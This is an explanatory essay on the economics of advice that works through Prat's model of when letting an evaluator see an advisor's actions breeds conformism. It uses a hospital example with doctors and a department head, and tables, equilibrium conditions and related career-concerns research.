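# Does Seeing an Advisor's Actions Improve or Worsen the Advice?

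## What can be revealed about an advisor, and to whom?

In the economics of advice, transparency is the extent to which other people can see what an advisor did and how it turned out. An advisor is anyone with private information who recommends or decides on behalf of somebody else, such as a doctor, a fund manager or an official who briefs a minister. Observation leaves an advisor less room for carelessness or self-dealing, which is why most people expect it to improve what advisors do, but it also gives the advisor a reason to try to impress whoever is watching. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) proved that an advisor who wants to seem able will, under certain conditions, ignore useful evidence and do what people expect of an able advisor, which is known as conformism.

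Suppose a hospital doctor has to advise a patient either to continue a conservative treatment or to undergo a new procedure. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives this choice as a typical one for experts. The doctor has examined the patient and read the scans, and has formed an impression from them. Economists call this impression her signal, meaning private and imperfect evidence about the true state of the world, which here is whether the procedure would serve the patient better. An able doctor is one whose signals are more reliable.

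The patient receives the doctor's advice. The head of the doctor's department is the evaluator, because he has to judge her ability when he decides each year whether to renew her contract. Economists call the doctor the agent and the party she acts for the principal. In Prat's model, the principal is also the evaluator. The department head fits both roles, since he wants patients to get the right treatment and also decides which doctors stay.

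### The action, the consequence, the reasons and the interests

The hospital could disclose four things about the doctor. Her action is what she recommended or, where she decides for herself, what she did. The consequence is how well it turned out. Her reasons are the record of how she reached the recommendation, and her interests are what she stands to gain from one answer rather than the other. The same four things exist for fund managers and policy advisers.

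| | Doctor | Fund manager | Policy adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Recommends the procedure | Buys and sells particular shares | Recommends a reform |
| Consequence | The patient does well or badly | The fund's return over the year | The reform works or fails, perhaps years later |
| Reasons | Case notes, a written justification | The strategy as explained to clients | Memos, minutes, transcripts |
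| Interests | Payments from a device maker | Fees that vary with the product sold | Ties to a party or an industry |

Prat's argument depends on keeping the action and the consequence apart. Action transparency means that the evaluator sees the action, and consequence transparency means that he sees the consequence. The head of department might learn from hospital statistics how often the doctor's advice was right without learning what she advised in any single case. Seeing both tells him more than seeing either. In Prat's model the consequence is 1 when the action fits the state of the world and 0 when it does not, so an evaluator who has both can work out the state: if the doctor advised the procedure and was wrong, the conservative treatment was the right one. From the bare fact that she was wrong, he cannot tell which kind of patient she misjudged. (Real medicine is less tidy, because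 a patient who never has the procedure never shows how it would have gone.)

An advisor's stated reasons are also actions. She chose to say each sentence in a justification or in the minutes of a meeting, and she may have chosen it with a reader in mind.

An advisor's interests are easier to isolate. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) compares three regimes in which the audience sees every action but knows different amounts about the private inducements attached to it. For example, a patient can know exactly what a doctor recommended without knowing who paid for the doctor's last conference. There is a separate literature on whether telling the patient helps.

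### The recipient, the evaluator and the public

The person who receives advice always observes it, so advice can be kept secret only from other people, and sometimes nobody else matters. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, model experts who want to appear well informed and whose evaluator judges them on their advice and on the true state, once it is known. Prat (2002) pointed out in the discussion-paper version of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that the expert's only action in such a model is a message to the evaluator, who observes it by definition. A private physician whose patients decide whether to come back is in this position. The patients she advises are also her evaluators, so no confidentiality rule can hide her advice from them.

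In the hospital, the patient and the head of department are different people, so the hospital can choose whether to show the head the doctor's recommendations. If it does, it can attach the doctor's name or present the whole department's advice together, in which case the head learns about the department but little about the doctor. The hospital can also choose when to show them, since a recommendation looks different on the day it is made than it does a year later beside the result.

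The audience outside the hospital includes future patients, the press and other hospitals that might hire the doctor. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, a survey of research on company managers, stress that current and potential future employers assess a manager all the time, and that this creates bad incentives as well as good ones. Making a record public exposes it to more evaluators, which can have different effects from showing it to one employer. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, finds that when a principal rates several agents whose talents are correlated, publishing the ratings weakens the agents' incentives, so the principal prefers confidential ratings while the agents prefer public ones. That model is about how hard people work, not whether they report what they know, so it does not settle who should read a doctor's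 recommendations, but it is a reason to consider disclosure to each audience separately.

### What the doctor wants and what the evaluator learns

An advisor has career concerns when she wants others to think her able because her future work depends on it. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* describes how this works for wages. No contract ties a manager's pay to her output, but her wage next year depends on how much employers expect her to produce, and so on how able they think she is. Because they judge her ability from her current performance, that performance affects her later pay as if by an implicit contract.

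The doctor wants to keep her job. Prat likewise assumes that the agent has no preference among the possible actions and only maximises her chance of being retained. Reputation can also bring influence. In Lukyanov's model, the principal always follows a safe recommendation but follows a risky one more often when the expert has a better reputation, as a hospital committee might.

A disclosure rule can affect the head of department, the principal, through discipline and sorting. Discipline is how well the doctor's present action serves him, measured here by how many patients get the right treatment. Sorting is how well he can tell able doctors from less able ones. One can improve while the other worsens. In Holmström's model of effort, a manager has less reason to work hard to prove her ability when her employer already knows it well, so better information about ability weakens discipline even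 as it makes sorting easier.

Sorting relies on Bayes' rule, which revises a belief in light of new evidence by weighing each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Take Prat's numerical example, adapted here to a hospital. Half of all doctors are able, and half of all patients need the procedure. An able doctor always recognises a patient who needs the procedure, but with other patients her signal is no better than a coin toss. A less able doctor's signal is a coin toss for every patient.

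Suppose 80 such doctors have one patient each, and 40 of the doctors are able. Of the able doctors, 20 have a patient who needs the procedure, and all 20 get the signal "procedure". The other 20 are equally likely to get either signal, so 10 of them also get "procedure". Of the 40 less able doctors, 20 get it by chance. So 50 doctors get the signal "procedure", and 30 of them, or 3/5, are able. The remaining 30 doctors get the signal "conservative treatment", and only 10 of them, or 1/3, are able.

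If the head of department could observe a doctor's signal directly, his belief that she is able would rise from 1/2 to 3/5 after the first signal and fall to 1/3 after the second. Prat calls the signal that raises this belief the smart one because of what it implies about the doctor. In this example, the smart signal is less reliable for the patient than the other signal. "Procedure" is correct for 30 of the 50 patients concerned, or 60 per cent, and "conservative treatment" for 20 of the 30, or 67 per cent.

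The head of department sees at most the doctors' recommendations, not their signals, and what he can infer from the recommendations depends on how doctors behave. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and belief in which no doctor would gain by acting differently, given how the evaluator will judge her, and the evaluator judges correctly, given how doctors act. In a separating equilibrium, different signals lead to different actions. If each of the 80 doctors recommends what her signal suggests, her recommendation reveals her signal, and the head of department can apply the figures of 3/5 and 1/3. In this case, 50 patients get the right treatment.

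In a pooling equilibrium, every doctor takes the same action whatever the signal. If all 80 doctors recommend the procedure, 40 patients get the right treatment. The recommendations tell the head of department nothing new, so he still believes that each doctor is as likely to be able as not. Results do not help him either, because they depend only on which patient each doctor had. Prat's theorem is about how what he sees determines which of these patterns can last.

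Advice can also be only partly informative. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts receive signals of continuously varying strength and can send any message they like, yet in equilibrium they send at most two different messages. People sometimes reveal less than theory allows. In the laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, misreporting was pervasive even where truthful reporting could be an equilibrium.

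### Why economists expect more information to help

The presumption in favour of openness has a precise theoretical basis. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. The principal sees a payoff *x*, which depends partly on the effort *a* and partly on luck, and the two sides agree in advance how pay will depend on *x*. Suppose that both can also observe something else, *y*, such as a supervisor's report, and can make pay depend on that too. Holmström proved that this can make both of them strictly better off if and only if *y* carries information about the effort that *x* does not already contain. Formally, *y* is worthless exactly when the joint density of the two observations factors as

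f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because effort then enters only through the second factor, where *y* does not appear.

One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may fail because of a part he maintains or one he does not control. If the parties can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more for the same running time if it was the part he does not control. Even a very noisy observation has some value if it is free to collect and use, because the contract can give it a small enough weight. Extra information cannot hurt the principal, because the parties could always write the contract they would have written without it.

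Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists a doctor treating a patient among the relationships to which the basic model applies. If so, the hospital should let the head of department see everything. Holmström's 1979 paper also extends the analysis to an agent who learns something about the circumstances before she acts, as a doctor does when she knows things about the patient that the head of department does not. The result still holds except in very unusual cases.

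Holmström's assumption about contracts fails for advisors. The head of department has not agreed in advance what the doctor will receive for each combination of recommendation and result. He only decides whether to renew her contract, and he will use whatever he knows about her when he does. He cannot credibly promise to disregard a recommendation he has read, so he cannot return to the old arrangement. Holmström noted that an informative observation may not improve matters if the parties use only a limited class of contracts. Adding a bonus for good results would not fully restore his conditions. Prat cites work by the economists Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy in which career concerns remain strong even when pay depends on what the parties observe, and concludes that the crucial gap is the lack of long-term contracts.

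Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) show in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that when reputation replaces the contract as the source of incentives, better information may strengthen or weaken them. Coarser information can also leave people better off, which cannot happen under explicit contracts. In one of their examples, a school reports exam results only as pass or fail. Employers learn less than they would from the grade, but a student who expects to score near the pass mark may have more reason to work.

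### Two reasons for keeping something secret

The usual argument for secrecy is a separate one. Outsiders may also learn what the principal learns and use it against her, which Prat calls the third-party rationale. Voters give up information about national security so that hostile countries do not get it. Shareholders tolerate secrecy about know-how that the company cannot patent, and investors in a fund lose money if competitors copy or anticipate its trades. In the hospital, secrecy protects the patient's privacy.

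Limiting who else sees the information, or when they see it, can often address this worry. The head of department can read the case notes in confidence. A fund can publish its holdings late. When Prat was writing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed that mutual funds disclose more often, usually with a lag of sixty days, which seemed long enough to prevent copying and front-running.

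The agency rationale concerns what the evaluator himself knows. The harm arises because the doctor expects the head of department to look at her recommendation and acts differently as a result. Confidentiality does not prevent this, because her reputation with him is at stake even if he reads the recommendation privately. A sixty-day delay does not help either if her contract comes up for renewal on day ninety. Preventing the harm requires that he never see the recommendation and that she be sure he won't.

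The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this second kind in United States v. Nixon, its 1974 Watergate ruling, which recognised executive privilege, the president's power to withhold information from Congress, the courts and the public. Prat quotes the court's reasoning that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". This harm can occur whenever advisers expect an audience to judge them, even if no foreign power learns anything.

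## Why can seeing what an advisor did make the advice worse?

A doctor who knows her department head will read her recommendation has to consider what it implies about her as well as what it does for the patient. Prat isolated this problem in a model where every relevant variable takes one of two values, so readers can check the argument with fractions.

### The model

The state of the world, *x*, is 1 if the patient needs the new procedure and 0 if the conservative treatment is better. The doctor's signal, *y*, and her action, *a*, are likewise 1 for the procedure and 0 for the conservative treatment. Her advice succeeds when *a* = *x*. She is either good or bad at reading patients, and her ability is unrelated to which patients she gets. Neither she nor the head of department knows which type she is, but both know how common good doctors are.

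Prat writes *q* with two subscripts for the chance that the signal is 1, given the state and the doctor's type. So q<sub>1g</sub> is the chance that a good doctor gets signal 1 from a patient who needs the procedure, and q<sub>0b</sub> is the chance that a bad doctor gets signal 1 from a patient who does not. He assumes that

0 < q<sub>0g</sub> < q<sub>0b</sub> < q<sub>1b</sub> < q<sub>1g</sub> < 1.

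Every doctor is therefore more likely to get signal 1 when the procedure is right, and good doctors get more accurate signals whether or not it is. Prat also assumes that a doctor who follows her signal succeeds more often than one who always picks the treatment that suits most patients. Without this assumption, ignoring the signal would not make patients worse off.

The doctor's payoff is the probability the head of department assigns to her being good, so she cares about the result only because it affects her reputation. The head of department gains when this year's advice succeeds. He also gains from knowing the doctor better, because that helps him decide whether to keep her or replace her with a random newcomer. Information about her cannot hurt him when he makes that choice, since he can ignore it. It can hurt him only by changing what she recommends beforehand.

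In the example of the 80 doctors, the two states are equally likely, and so are the two types. The chances of getting signal 1 are as follows.

| | Patient needs the procedure (*x* = 1) | Patient does not (*x* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good doctor | q<sub>1g</sub> = 1 | q<sub>0g</sub> = 1/2 |
| Bad doctor | q<sub>1b</sub> = 1/2 | q<sub>0b</sub> = 1/2 |

(Some of these values break Prat's strict inequalities, but he notes that a slight change would satisfy them and lead to similar conclusions.)

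In a 2004 version of the paper, Prat gives the same example of a fund manager who can buy either blue chips (shares of large, established companies) or shares of small technology firms. In the "boring" state, blue chips do better, and good and bad managers are equally poor at recognizing this. In the "exciting" state, technology shares do better, and only good managers reliably recognize it. He suggests this might be because the prospects of small technology firms are harder to evaluate.

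Among the 80 doctors, 3/5 of those who get signal 1 are good, compared with 1/3 of those who get signal 0, so signal 1 is the smart one. A doctor who gets signal 0 learns that she is less likely to be good, and she would rather the head of department did not find out that she got it.

### When the evaluator sees the recommendation

Suppose the head of department sees both the recommendation and the result, and assumes that doctors follow their signals. He can work out from the two what the patient needed, and he will form these beliefs about the doctor.

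| | Patient needed the procedure (*x* = 1) | Patient did not (*x* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| She recommended the procedure (*a* = 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She recommended conservative treatment (*a* = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

When the patient needed the procedure, all the good doctors and half of the bad ones would have recommended it, so two-thirds of those who did are good. Only bad doctors would have recommended the conservative treatment to such a patient, so the head of department's belief that the doctor is good falls to 0. When the patient did not need the procedure, both types were guessing, so the head of department learns nothing about ability from either recommendation.

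Now take a doctor whose signal is 0. She thinks that the conservative treatment is right with probability 2/3. If she recommends it, there is a 2/3 chance that the head of department's belief will be 1/2 and a 1/3 chance that it will be 0, so she expects a belief of 1/3. If she recommends the procedure instead, she expects

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9.

So she recommends the procedure, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong treatment. If it turns out to be unnecessary, the head of department thinks no worse of her, because good doctors make that mistake as often as bad ones, but if she withholds a necessary procedure, he knows that she is a bad doctor.

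The head of department can follow this reasoning too, so he will stop assuming that doctors follow their signals. Even then, the doctors will not settle into a stable mix of pretending and honesty. Suppose that half of the doctors with signal 0 recommend the procedure. A correct recommendation of the procedure is then weaker evidence of ability, and the head's belief that the doctor is good falls from 2/3 to 4/7 after he sees one. But a doctor who withholds a necessary procedure still reveals that she is bad. A doctor with signal 0 now expects 11/21 from recommending the procedure and still only 1/3 from honesty, so the remaining honest doctors want to switch as well. Prat proves for the whole model that if full honesty cannot last, no partly informative pattern can last either. Reversing the code, so that each doctor recommends the opposite of what her signal suggests, would also fail, because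 the head would decode it and every doctor would want to send the recommendation that stood for signal 1.

That leaves only pooling equilibria, in which all doctors make the same recommendation. If every doctor recommends the procedure, the head of department's belief stays at 1/2 whatever happens to the patient. A doctor who recommended the conservative treatment instead would gain nothing as long as the head thought no better of her for it, and he has no evidence against that view because no doctor does this in equilibrium. All doctors recommending the conservative treatment is also an equilibrium, and in this example it is equally bad. Half of the patients get the right treatment in both equilibria.

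Nobody is fooled in this equilibrium. The doctors as a group gain nothing from it, because the head of department's average estimate of the chance that a doctor is good must equal the true proportion of good doctors, which is 1/2 however they behave. Prat can therefore treat the principal's loss as a loss to everyone combined. Each doctor conforms only because she would look worse if she alone were honest.

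Real doctors care about their patients, but a slight concern would not be enough to make honesty an equilibrium here. For a doctor with signal 0, honesty raises the chance that her recommendation is correct by 1/3 and lowers her expected reputation by 2/9. She will therefore be honest only if she values a correct recommendation at least two-thirds as much as she would value changing the head of department's mind from certain that she is bad to certain that she is good. Some doctors surely do, particularly if their jobs are safe.

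### When the evaluator sees only the result

Suppose instead that the head of department learns only whether the doctor was right. If doctors follow their signals, a good doctor is right about every patient who needs the procedure and half of the others, or 3/4 of the time, and a bad doctor is right 1/2 of the time. The belief that a doctor is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. Prat's March 2005 manuscript gives 2/5 for the belief after a failure, which is an arithmetic slip. Successes make up 5/8 of cases and failures 3/8, and the two beliefs, weighted by these shares, must average to the initial 1/2, as they do with 1/3. The slip does not affect the argument, which depends only on success looking better than failure.

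The table below compares what a doctor expects the head of department to believe under the two rules, if the head assumes that doctors follow their signals.

| Her signal | Her recommendation | He sees recommendation and result | He sees only the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conservative treatment | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0 | Procedure | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1 | Procedure | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Conservative treatment | 0.20 | 0.44 |

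In the last column, each doctor does best by following her signal, and 5/8 of patients get the right treatment. The doctor with signal 0 even has a slightly better prospect than the doctor with signal 1, because her signal is more reliable and only reliability matters when the head of department cannot see which signal she acted on.

Prat proves in Proposition 1 that this holds throughout the model. When the evaluator sees only the consequence, there is always an equilibrium in which advisors follow their signals. If the evaluator expects this, he thinks better of an advisor who succeeds than of one who fails, because good advisors have more accurate signals in both states and so succeed more often. Since he sees nothing else, an advisor can improve her expected reputation only by improving her chance of success. Each signal is more likely to be right than wrong, because Prat assumes that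 the signals are worth following. An advisor therefore does best by following hers, as the evaluator expected.

The proposition shows only that honesty can last. Pooling, where every doctor recommends the same thing, is also an equilibrium under this rule, because success then reveals nothing about ability and no doctor has a reason to change. Prat compares the best equilibrium under each rule, which is reasonable for an institution that can encourage good habits. But secrecy might change nothing in a department where everyone already recommends the same thing.

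The proposition also requires that the evaluator cannot work out the action. If he knows that the doctor was wrong and a later scan shows that the patient needed the procedure, he can infer that she advised against it. Prat acknowledges that an investor can make a similar deduction when there are only two assets, because the fund's return and the price of each share reveal what the manager bought. He argues that this is unrealistic for funds that combine hundreds of stocks. A hospital that treats one condition in two ways is closer to the two-asset case, unless it reports only the doctor's success rate over many patients.

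### Why the evaluator also learns less

Seeing the recommendations makes things worse for the head of department in two ways. One is a loss in discipline: 40 of the 80 patients get the right treatment when he sees the recommendations, compared with 50 when he sees only the results.

Seeing the recommendations also keeps him from sorting good doctors from bad. When he sees only results, 50 doctors succeed, of whom 30 are good, and 30 fail, of whom 10 are good. If he keeps the 50 and replaces the 30 with newcomers, half of whom are good, he will have 45 good doctors next year. When he sees the recommendations, they are all the same, so he has no grounds for replacing anyone and keeps the 40 good doctors he started with. This makes little difference to patients. If all 80 doctors follow their signals next year, they would treat about 51 patients correctly if 45 of them are good, and 50 if 40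 are. Most of the damage in this example comes from the bad advice.

Seeing the recommendations can leave an evaluator knowing less about the doctors' ability. A recommendation is evidence of ability only if it depends on the doctor's signal, and a doctor who knows he will use it as evidence stops basing it on her signal. If doctors didn't expect him to read the recommendations, they would be very useful to him. Among 80 honest doctors, he would find 10 who had advised against a necessary procedure, all of them bad. By replacing only those 10, he could reach the same total of 45 good doctors without dismissing any good ones. He is therefore strongly tempted to look once the recommendations have been made, and doctors who foresee this will conform from the start.

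Economists already knew that information could weaken career incentives, but the earlier arguments were mostly about effort. Dewatripont and colleagues set out a two-period version of Holmström's model, in which a manager's performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck. The manager works up to the point where

marginal cost of effort = δ · σ<sub>θ</sub>² / (σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²).

Here δ is the weight she gives to next year's wage, σ<sub>θ</sub>² is the variance of talent, which measures how uncertain employers are about it, and σ<sub>ε</sub>² is the variance of luck. The fraction is how much one extra unit of performance raises the employers' estimate of her talent. If the two variances are equal, it is 1/2. If employers learn enough beforehand to cut σ<sub>θ</sub>² to a third of σ<sub>ε</sub>², it falls to 1/4, and she works less, although sorting has improved. Information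 that removes some of the luck from her measured performance raises the fraction, so she works more. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's original analysis and finds that its results remain qualitatively the same.

Dewatripont and colleagues show the same trade-off in a numerical example about pass-or-fail exam results. A student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and she does not know which. Effort adds one point to her grade, but she dislikes it as much as losing between 1/3 and 2/3 of a point of reputation. If employers see exact grades, effort helps her only if her talent is 0, when it makes her look like a 1. She expects to gain at most 1/3 from it, so she doesn't work. If employers instead see only whether she passed, with a pass mark of 1, and expect every student to work, a pass gives her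 the average reputation of 2 and a fail gives her 0. Not working would then carry a one-in-three risk of failing and lose her 2/3 on average, so she works. But everybody passes, so employers cannot tell a student with talent 5 from one with talent 0, as they could with exact grades.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, gives another reason why information can reduce effort. When a principal can learn about performance more easily, her threats may become less credible. For example, an employer might threaten to dismiss anyone with poor results, but if she can easily discover that a poor result was bad luck, she will want to keep the worker. Workers who expect this have less to fear from poor results, though the employer does learn who is worth keeping.

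In a 2002 version of his paper, Prat wrote that none of the effort-based papers had an example of more information worsening both discipline and sorting. This is because slacking does not hide a manager's talent. Employers can predict how hard she will work and allow for it when they judge her performance. The head of department can also predict that his doctors will conform, but he cannot allow for it, because they make the same recommendation whatever their signals. Prat found a closer precedent in work by Christopher Avery and Margaret Meyer on advisors who may be biased. They argued that tracking an advisor's past recommendations can sometimes worsen discipline without improving sorting.

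### Conforming without anyone to copy

The word "conformism" suggests people imitating one another, and some models of reputation describe this. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information because they worry about their reputations in the labour market. People may also copy for reasons unrelated to reputation, such as when they infer from earlier choices that others knew something they do not.

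Prat's model has only one advisor, so there is nobody to copy. The doctor would recommend the procedure even if she knew nothing about what other doctors were doing, because she is conforming to the head of department's idea of what an able doctor would recommend. A hospital could prevent copying by making doctors write their recommendations before they see anyone else's, but Prat's problem would remain as long as the head of department still read them.

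The conformist choice also isn't necessarily cautious or popular. In the hospital example it is the new procedure, and in the fund example it is the portfolio of small technology firms. A manager who buys those shares may look independent-minded while ignoring her own research.

The doctor also differs from a yes-man, who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. Prat discusses a model of this by Canice Prendergast, in which a worker investigates a question on which the manager has some information of her own. The worker has a hint of what she knows, and he shades his report towards it because his pay can depend on the report. Paying him the same whatever he reports would make him fully honest, but he would then investigate as little as he could. In Prat's model, the head of department has no private view of the patient for the doctor to echo. She only needs to know which mistakes good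 doctors rarely make.

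## When does seeing the advisor's actions help instead?

In the hospital example, recommending the procedure to everyone is safe for a doctor's reputation, because good doctors recommend it unnecessarily as often as bad ones do. If good doctors were also better at recognising patients who don't need it, an unnecessary procedure would hurt a doctor's reputation, and she might do better by giving honest advice.

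### How lopsided ability has to be

Prat calculated the point at which honesty breaks down. Write *p* for the share of patients who need the procedure and γ for the share of doctors who are good. The four *q*s are again the chances of getting signal 1, with the state as the first subscript and the doctor's type as the second. If the head of department sees both recommendations and results, there is an equilibrium in which doctors follow their signals if and only if

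p/(1 − p) × L ≤ (q<sub>0b</sub> − q<sub>0g</sub>) / (q<sub>1g</sub> − q<sub>1b</sub>) ≤ p/(1 − p) × U,

where

L = [γq<sub>0g</sub> + (1 − γ)q<sub>0b</sub>] / [γq<sub>1g</sub> + (1 − γ)q<sub>1b</sub>]

and

U = [γ(1 − q<sub>0g</sub>) + (1 − γ)(1 − q<sub>0b</sub>)] / [γ(1 − q<sub>1g</sub>) + (1 − γ)(1 − q<sub>1b</sub>)].

This is condition (4) in the 2005 paper. The ratio in the middle compares two advantages good doctors have over bad ones. The numerator is how much less often good doctors get signal 1 from a patient who does not need the procedure, and the denominator is how much more often they get it from a patient who does. A low ratio means that good doctors are better than bad ones mainly at spotting patients who need the procedure.

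p/(1 − p) is the odds that a patient needs the procedure. Signal 1 is the smart one when the middle ratio is below these odds, and signal 0 is when it is above them. L and U determine how far the ratio can be from the odds before honesty fails. L is the rate at which doctors as a group get signal 1 from patients who do not need the procedure, divided by the rate from patients who do. It is below 1 because signals carry information. U is defined the same way for signal 0 and is above 1. The condition therefore allows one signal to be better news about the doctor than the other, but not much better.

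Prat's Proposition 3 again compares the best equilibrium under each rule. If condition (4) holds, showing the head of department the recommendations leaves the doctors' behaviour unchanged and improves sorting. If it fails, showing them worsens both discipline and sorting. So in this model, seeing the recommendations can at most help the head judge which doctors are good, and it never improves the advice itself.

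To see where the line falls in the example, keep everything the same except the rate at which good doctors get signal 1 from patients who do not need the procedure. Call this error rate *e*. It was 1/2 before. The middle ratio is now 1 − 2e and L is (1 + 2e)/3, so honesty requires

1 − 2e ≥ (1 + 2e)/3,

which means that *e* must be 1/4 or less. The table shows what a doctor with signal 0 expects the head to believe about her if he assumes that doctors are honest, and how many of the 80 patients get the right treatment in the best equilibrium.

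| Good doctors' error rate *e* | Belief if she is honest | Belief if she recommends the procedure | Patients treated correctly, head sees recommendations and results | Patients treated correctly, head sees only results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 60 | 60 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 58 | 58 |
| 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 55 | 55 |
| 2/5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 40 | 52 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 40 | 50 |

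A small increase in the error rate can sharply reduce the number of patients who get the right treatment. At an error rate of 1/4, a doctor with signal 0 is indifferent, and 55 patients get the right treatment. Just above 1/4, no informative equilibrium exists, so the number falls to 40. If a hospital slightly misjudges how its good doctors differ from its bad ones, opening the records could therefore lead to far fewer patients getting the right treatment.

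The gain in sorting is smaller. Suppose that *e* is 1/4, all doctors are honest, and the applicants for their jobs turn out to be weaker than usual, with only one in four of them good. Nobody knew this when the doctors made their recommendations. If the head sees only results, he keeps the 55 doctors who succeeded, of whom 35 are good. He replaces the 25 who failed, because only a fifth of them are good, and ends up with about 41 good doctors. If he also sees the recommendations, he can separate the 15 failed doctors who recommended an unnecessary procedure, a third of whom are good, from the 10 who withheld a necessary one, all of whom are bad. He keeps the 15, replaces the 10, and ends up with between 42 and 43 good doctors.

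### When ability shows in both answers

At an error rate of 0, the good doctors in the table are always right and the bad ones always guess, whichever treatment the patient needs. This is a special case of symmetric ability, in which each type of doctor is equally accurate in both states. Let a good doctor be right with probability r<sub>g</sub> and a bad one with probability r<sub>b</sub>, so that

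q<sub>1g</sub> = r<sub>g</sub>, q<sub>0g</sub> = 1 − r<sub>g</sub>, q<sub>1b</sub> = r<sub>b</sub> and q<sub>0b</sub> = 1 − r<sub>b</sub>.

The middle ratio in condition (4) is then (r<sub>g</sub> − r<sub>b</sub>)/(r<sub>g</sub> − r<sub>b</sub>), or 1. Write Q for the average accuracy of all doctors, γr<sub>g</sub> + (1 − γ)r<sub>b</sub>. L becomes (1 − Q)/Q and U becomes Q/(1 − Q). The left inequality is

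p(1 − Q) ≤ (1 − p)Q,

which simplifies to p ≤ Q. The right inequality simplifies in the same way to 1 − p ≤ Q. Condition (4) therefore holds whenever Q is at least as large as both *p* and 1 − *p*.

Prat already assumes this. He requires that signals be worth following, which in the symmetric case means that Q exceeds max(p, 1 − p), the success rate of a doctor who always picks the treatment that suits most patients. So if ability helps equally with both kinds of patient and the signals are worth following, revealing the recommendations does no harm.

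Seeing actions also does no good in the symmetric case. The head's belief after a correct recommendation is γr<sub>g</sub>/Q whichever treatment the doctor recommended, and his belief after a mistake is the same for both kinds of mistake. Once he knows the result, he learns nothing more about ability from the recommendation. Seeing actions helps only in intermediate cases, where one kind of mistake reveals more about ability than the other, but not so much more that every doctor avoids it.

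A radiologist who checks X-rays for fractures is probably close to the symmetric case, because skill should reduce both missed fractures and false alarms. Suppose that half of radiologists are good and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the others are right 70 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy is 80 per cent. If a third of the patients have a fracture, this is higher than the 67 per cent a radiologist would achieve by always reporting "no fracture", so a hospital could read every report without giving any radiologist a reason to distort it.

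Seeing the advisor's actions is more likely to worsen the advice when the advisor tells a company whether its market is about to change. In the 2002 version of the paper, Prat suggests reading the two states as "business as usual" and a structural change that only good agents spot. An advisor who reports no change therefore risks looking unable to spot one, and an advisor who wants to seem able will predict change whether or not she has evidence of it.

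The same thing can happen when there are more than two possible answers. Prat gives an example with three, in which an advisor who gives one answer and is right ends up with a reputation of 1/2, while an advisor who gives another and is wrong ends up with 3/5, so nobody would report honestly. His general result is weaker than condition (4) because it rules out full honesty but not partly informative advice.

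Prior beliefs about the state can also matter. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, find that when the prior is strong enough, the principal does best to observe either the expert's action or its consequences, depending on the case, but never both.

### The promise not to look

Where condition (4) fails, the head of department should promise in advance not to read the recommendations. But the circumstances that make the promise valuable also make it tempting to break. Suppose the doctors believe the promise and follow their signals, and one applicant in four is good, as before. If the good doctors' error rate is 0, secretly reading the recommendations gains the head nothing. If it is 1/4, he gains 1.25 good doctors on average, and if it is 1/2, he gains 2.5.

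Prat proves a general version of this in the 2002 paper. He holds fixed how often each signal occurs in each state and how often good agents are right, and varies only how lopsided their ability is. As the smart signal gets smarter, the principal gains more from looking at an honest agent's action afterwards, but she is also more likely to do better by committing beforehand not to look.

The doctors may also undermine the promise. In the original example, a doctor who recommended the procedure always gains if the head finds out. His belief rises from 3/5 to 2/3 if she was right, and from 1/3 to 1/2 if she was wrong. A doctor who recommended the conservative treatment always loses. If doctors can show him their files, those who recommended the procedure will, and he will infer that the rest recommended the conservative treatment. Secrecy therefore has to be mandatory for the doctors as well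 as the head.

### Advisors who know how good they are

Prat assumes that doctors do not know their own ability, which seems unrealistic for anyone who has practised for years. He tests this assumption in section 5 of the 2002 version, using the original example with an error rate of 1/2. Each doctor now gets a hint about whether she is good, and the hint is right with probability *k*. At *k* = 1/2 the hint is worthless, and at *k* = 1 she knows for certain.

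If doctors know their type, good doctors can be honest even when their recommendations are visible. In one equilibrium, they follow their signals, while bad doctors ignore theirs and recommend the procedure with probability (1 + √41)/8, or about 93 per cent of the time. A good doctor never misses a patient who needs the procedure, so when her signal is 0 she is certain that the conservative treatment is right and can recommend it without fear. Fifty of the 80 patients get the right treatment, as many as if every doctor were honest, because a bad doctor's signal is no better than a coin toss.

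A little self-knowledge does not have this effect. Prat proves that there is still no informative equilibrium if *k* is below √7 − 2, or about 0.65. A doctor whose sense of her own ability is right only three times in five will conform as if she had no such sense. He also notes evidence that people know something about their own skills but tend to overrate them, and his model does not include this overconfidence.

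Knowing their own ability can also push advisors to contradict what everyone believes instead. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients need the procedure, and that good doctors are right 95 per cent of the time and weak doctors 60 per cent of the time, with either kind of patient. A good doctor whose signal favours the conservative treatment can be 89 per cent sure that it is right. A weak doctor with the same signal can be only 39 per cent sure, and should recommend the procedure. Because only good doctors have a sound reason to go against the odds, doing so looks like confidence, and a weak doctor may do it just to appear confident.

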